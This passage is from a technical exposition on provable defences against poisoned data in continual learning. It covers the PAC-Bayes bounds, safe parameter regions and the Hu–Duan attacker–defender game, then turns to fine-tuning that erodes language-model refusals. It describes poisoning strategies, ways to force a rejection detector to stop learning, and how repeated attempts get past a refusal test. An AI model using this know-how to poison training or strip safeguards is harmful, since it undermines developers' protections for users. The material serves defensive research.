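Friedman and Meir make no assumption about how two tasks are related, and their basic bound holds for any model and training algorithm. They describe a learner as a probability distribution over hypotheses, which are the models it might use. Let $Q_{\text{old}}$ be this distribution after the old task and $Q_{\text{new}}$ the one after the new task. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the expected loss on the old task after the new one is at most

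$$\hat L_{\text{new}}(Q_{\text{new}})+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{new}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{old}})+\frac1{2\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_{\text{old}}}\!\left[e^{2\lambda\left(L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h)\right)}\right]$$

plus a sampling error. The bound adds up how badly the learner fits the new data, how far it has moved from its old distribution, and how strongly the two tasks disagree. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the balance between these terms.

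This bound holds even against an adversary, who can still make it too loose to be useful. Take $\lambda=10$, and suppose that 1% of the old learner's probability lies on hypotheses that fail the old task completely and solve the new one perfectly, while the rest do equally well on both. The disagreement term alone is then 0.77, and the highest possible loss is 1. The learner also can't calculate this term from the new data, because the term depends on the true loss on the old task.

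For an idealized learner, Friedman and Meir prove a bound that does not depend on the order of tasks. After each task, this learner multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by $e^{-\lambda\cdot\text{loss}}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging the tasks. If the learner saw $m_i$ examples of task $i$, its expected loss on that task is at most

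$$\frac{\lambda}{8m_i}+L_i(P)$$

however many other tasks it learns. Here $L_i(P)$ is the average loss of the distribution $P$ that the learner started with, so the guarantee is modest: the learner does hardly worse on an old task than before it had learned anything. (A stronger assumption about the tasks gives a bound that vanishes.)

The theorem requires a non-negative covariance between tasks, which roughly means that hypotheses that do well on task $i$ tend to do well on the others too. An adversary can violate this condition by designing a task that the good hypotheses for task $i$ do poorly on. The learner must also keep a probability for every hypothesis, which is impractical for a large network.

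### Guarantees for every future dataset

Some guarantees hold whatever data come next. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call an update rule $\mathcal M$ safe at level $\delta$ if

$$\forall \mathcal D':\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\theta+\mathcal M(\theta,\mathcal D'),x,y\right)\right]\le\delta$$

where $\theta$ are the current parameters, $\mathcal D'$ is the new dataset, and $\phi$ measures errors on examples $(x,y)$ of the old task. The new dataset may come from an attacker. As they point out, a rule that never changes the model is safe in this sense if the model was good enough to begin with.

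To allow some learning, the method calculates a region of parameter space in which every setting meets the requirement. If a training update takes the parameters outside this region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside.

For example, suppose a classifier outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and an old input $(1,\,0.1)$ needs a positive output. If $w_1$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and $w_2$ between −4 and 4, the output is at least $0.5-0.4=0.1$, so any weights in this box classify the old input correctly. If an attacker's data pull the weights to $(-2,\,3)$, the method moves them back to $(0.5,\,3)$, where the output is 0.8. For a deep network, the method carries such intervals from layer to layer to bound the final output. With several old tasks, the weights must stay within the overlap of all their boxes.

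*Provably Safe Model Updates* also corrects for the limited number of held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples exceeds the certified rate by at most 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples, and by at most 1.2 points with 10,000. This holds only if the held-out examples were not used to choose the region.

Some earlier work had the same aim. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) also keeps weights inside boxes, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find that its boxes tend to collapse, leaving no room to learn. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees for some methods that reserve separate parameters for each task. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) has the weaker goal of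 preserving a network's proven correctness "as much as possible" during retraining.

The protection reduces plasticity. Interval bounds become looser with every layer, so in a deep network the early layers may get such narrow intervals that they are practically frozen. Enlarging the region does not always help. In one experiment, the calculation kept enlarging the region, but mostly by freeing weights with little influence on the output, and the smaller regions from early in the calculation allowed better learning of the next task.

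On Split MNIST, a small convolutional network with this protection was competitive with other methods in the class-incremental setting. Storing 15,000 old examples made it more accurate than a replay method with a large store. For CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a pretrained network on the first task and then updated only its last layer.

The guarantee covers only inputs like those of the old task. It therefore does not protect against an attacker who can add a hidden trigger to the test images, or one who poisoned the old task before the region was calculated. It also does not cover performance on the new task. If the attacker chooses tasks whose solutions lie outside the region, the learner retains the old task but learns almost nothing new.

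### The game between attacker and defender

A safe region limits damage by restricting where the weights can go. Hu and Duan ask whether a learner that may go anywhere can still reach a good model while someone poisons its data. At each step, the learner minimizes

$$\text{loss on task } t+\tfrac12\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t}$$

where the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty resists movement in each direction. EWC is one example. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and the defender's move is to choose $H_t$.

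They classify attacks by three properties. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, $K$ the number of tasks attacked, and $M$ the largest average squared perturbation size for any attacked task.

- An attack is *frequent* if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and *infrequent* if $K$ stays below a fixed number.
- It is *unbounded* if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, and *bounded* if $M$ grows more slowly.
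- It is *shifted* if the perturbation has a nonzero mean given everything known when the attacker chooses it. Otherwise it is zero-mean noise.

| Frequency | Budget per attacked task | Pattern | Can regularization guarantee that excess risk tends to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | bounded or unbounded | shifted | no |
| Frequent | unbounded | noise | no |
| Infrequent | bounded or unbounded | shifted or noise | yes, with a test that rejects suspicious tasks |
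| Frequent | bounded | noise | yes, and a tailored penalty speeds it up |

The positive results in the table come from linear regression under further assumptions. The two negative results form Theorem 3.1, which shows that on some problems, no method of this form has a provable guarantee.

The proof needs only one weight. Every task gives one noisy reading of the same number $w^\star$, and the learner moves part of the way from its current estimate to the reading:

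$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(\text{reading}_t+\eta_t)$$

The defender chooses $c_t$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker chooses $\eta_t$. Suppose $w^\star=5$, the learner starts at 0, and the clean readings have no noise. The attacker adds 1 to each reading, which requires only a small, constant budget. With $c_t=\tfrac12$, the estimates are 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63 and so on, approaching 6. A learner that keeps moving therefore ends up wrong by 1. If it increases its penalty so quickly that it stops early, some of its initial error remains. The estimate passes 5 on the way, but the learner has no way to tell when to stop.

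With zero-mean noise, the learner's best option is to average its readings, which divides the variance of the noise by the number of tasks. If the variance grows as fast as the number of tasks, more tasks don't make the average more accurate. The variance of the average is 1 both with 100 tasks and a noise variance of 100, and with 10,000 tasks and a noise variance of 10,000.

The theorem covers only regularization-based methods, but no other learner would do better against the attacker in this proof, who poisons every task. Readings of 5 shifted by 1 look exactly like clean readings of 6, even to a learner that has stored them all. An attack that reaches only a tenth of the tasks is also frequent, but memory can help against it. If the clean readings have no noise, a learner that stores every reading can take the median and get exactly 5, while a learner that only averages them ends at 5.1.

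### Rejecting tasks when attacks are rare

If attacks are infrequent, the defender can try to detect them and reject the poisoned tasks. However, a sudden large change in the weights is an ambiguous sign, because a clean task that repairs earlier damage can also cause one. Suppose the learner in the example moves halfway to each reading. A poisoned reading of 9 moves a correct estimate of 5 up by 2. If earlier attacks had already pushed the estimate to 9, a clean reading of 5 would move it down by 2.

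Hu and Duan avoid this problem by combining the last two changes so that everything before them cancels. For the halfway learner, let $u_t=w_t-w_{t-1}$. Then

$$u_t-\tfrac12u_{t-1}=\tfrac12\left(\text{reading}_t-\text{reading}_{t-1}\right)$$

so the score compares the two latest tasks directly. If both are clean and noiseless, it is zero, however wrong the current estimate is. A high score does not show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the learner discards both and returns to the weights it had before them.

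They prove that in linear regression this defense brings the expected squared error down to the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of any false alarm. The attacker may poison only labels, one set of weights must fit all the clean tasks, and enough tasks must carry information about every direction. The proof also relies on the attacker not knowing the next task's inputs, because that task helps to expose the current one. Someone who designs consecutive tasks would break this assumption. In the example, two neighboring readings with the same shift agree with each other, so the score rises only where the shift begins or ends.

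The bound becomes useful only after many tasks. In the single-number problem, with 10 attacked tasks out of 100 and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the bound is about 20 times the variance of one clean reading. It falls to a fifth of that variance after 10,000 tasks if there are still only 10 attacks. The bound is loose partly because the alarm threshold must be very high when the shape of the ordinary noise is unknown. For 100 tasks, the threshold is about 45 times the usual score. A lower threshold is enough if the noise doesn't have heavy tails.

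The defense did better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Hu and Duan split CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images and trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen, pretrained vision transformer. The attacker added 10 to every feature in ten randomly chosen tasks. The score peaked at each attack, and the defense kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked learner. The defense also detected every attack on a convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. However, the attack on CIFAR-100 was crude, and neither experiment tested an attacker who tried to keep the score low.

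Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable during the attacks even without the defense, so an accuracy test would not have revealed them. The detection score requires more memory than an accuracy test, since the exact version stores about $3p^2$ numbers for $p$ weights. For the linear classifier in this experiment, that would be about 71 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An approximation that ignores interactions between weights needs only a few numbers per weight.

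### Adjusting the penalty when every task is noisy

Rejecting poisoned tasks doesn't work if nearly every task contains poisoned data, because the learner would discard almost everything. Hu and Duan therefore keep all the tasks and change the penalty. For any fixed penalty, the attacker does the most damage by putting the whole noise budget into the direction where it moves the weights most harmfully. The defender raises the penalty in the most exposed directions until the attacker gains equally from any of them. The learner then responds more slowly in those directions to all new data, clean or poisoned.

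They prove that the resulting error is of order $M/T$ in the special case where the exposed directions stay the same over time. The standard penalty, equivalent to EWC, has the same rate, but the constant in its bound depends on the single most vulnerable direction and can therefore be much larger.

In the experiment, the attacker could add noise to every task of CIFAR-100. The tailored penalty kept accuracy higher than EWC did, and iCaRL, which stored five images per class, did worst. iCaRL had done better than EWC under the rare, shifted attacks because its clean stored images counteracted them. Whether replay works better than EWC can therefore depend on the attack.

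This defense works only if the noise averages out. An attacker with the same budget can push in the same direction every time, and the theorem on frequent, shifted attacks then applies.

### Practical safeguards

Most engineers can't prove theorems about their networks, but they can control how the data arrive and which updates they keep.

| Safeguard | What it can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
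| Screening data | very little in general, since detection depends on the attack | loses some clean data |
| Randomizing the order | low expected forgetting in linear models, if nobody changes the tasks after the draw | tasks must wait until the draw selects them |
| Keeping all old data | recovery of all old skills, if the data are clean, one model can solve every task and retraining works | storage, computation and privacy |
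| Keeping frozen copies | an exact return to an earlier state | storage, and everything learned since then |
| Testing before accepting | a limit on measured forgetting of the tested tasks, whatever the new data | test data for every old task, and rejected updates |

Testing works best together with frozen copies. The engineer trains a copy of the model on the new data, tests it on held-out examples of the old tasks, and replaces the old model only if the copy passes. This procedure can be used with data from any attacker and with any kind of network.

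A test like this can still let forgetting accumulate. If the rule allows accuracy to fall by one percentage point per update, and each test compares the new model with the previous one, 50 accepted updates can lower accuracy by 50 points. The engineer should therefore compare every version with the same fixed standard. This matters most against the sequences that make a linear learner forget almost everything, because each of their steps is tiny.

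Testing many tasks also requires more data. With 1,000 held-out examples of one task, the measured error rate can be too low by up to 3.9 points at 95% confidence. For the same confidence across 1,000 tasks at once, the margin rises to 7 points, and the engineer has to run a million test examples after every update. If the attacker can see which updates pass, the examples gradually stop being a fair sample, because the attacker can adapt the data to them.

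An accuracy test on old tasks does not measure plasticity. To measure it, the engineer could train a copy of the model and a new network on a reserved clean task and compare the results, which would take two extra training runs. The accuracy test would also miss the first phase of accumulative poisoning, which makes the model oversensitive. The test would reject the later update that causes the collapse, but restoring the version just before that update would bring back the oversensitive model. The engineer therefore needs older copies and some idea of when the poisoning began.

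An attacker can use any safeguard that rejects updates to stop the system from learning, simply by making each update look suspicious. Hu and Duan's detector discards two tasks per alarm, so if it worked perfectly, poisoning every second task would make it discard everything, including the clean half. The network would be undamaged and could still learn from clean data, but the system would have stopped learning. A limit on forgetting that holds for all data must allow the system to stop learning in this way, because some data are incompatible with the old tasks.

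### Safety training as an old task

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and then often let others fine-tune them, for example on a company's own documents. Safety training then becomes an earlier task, and the new data may contain nothing that reinforces it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite studies in which such fine-tuning quickly eroded many safeguards, even when the users had no bad intentions. They also cite defenses that failed against more sophisticated attackers.

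Safeguards can erode without an attacker, just as ordinary forgetting can happen without one. Data chosen to do harm could plausibly erode them faster than random data would. The BrainWash attack usually had this effect on the old skills of image classifiers, but a classifier's accuracy is much simpler than a language model's behavior, so the result may not carry over.

A safe region could in principle protect refusals. The measure $\phi$ would be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the method would keep every update within a region where that share stays low. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers. They fine-tuned a hate-speech classifier that uses the internal features of language models, and extended a classifier of English product reviews to other languages. In the review experiment, they obtained useful guarantees for the original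 task and improved on the baseline for the new languages. These results don't show that the method would work for a model that writes answers, and its bounds become looser in deeper networks.

The protection depends on who runs the training. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can move every update back into the safe region, or refuse to release a model that fails a test. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip both steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that developers could require safe updates in their terms of use, but this would work only if users followed the terms. They note that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines permit planned updates to medical models if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

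A safety test after fine-tuning has the same weakness as a test of random task orders. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, we can be 95% confident that it would answer at most about 0.3% of requests of that kind. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying different requests, including kinds that the test never covered, and needs only one that works.
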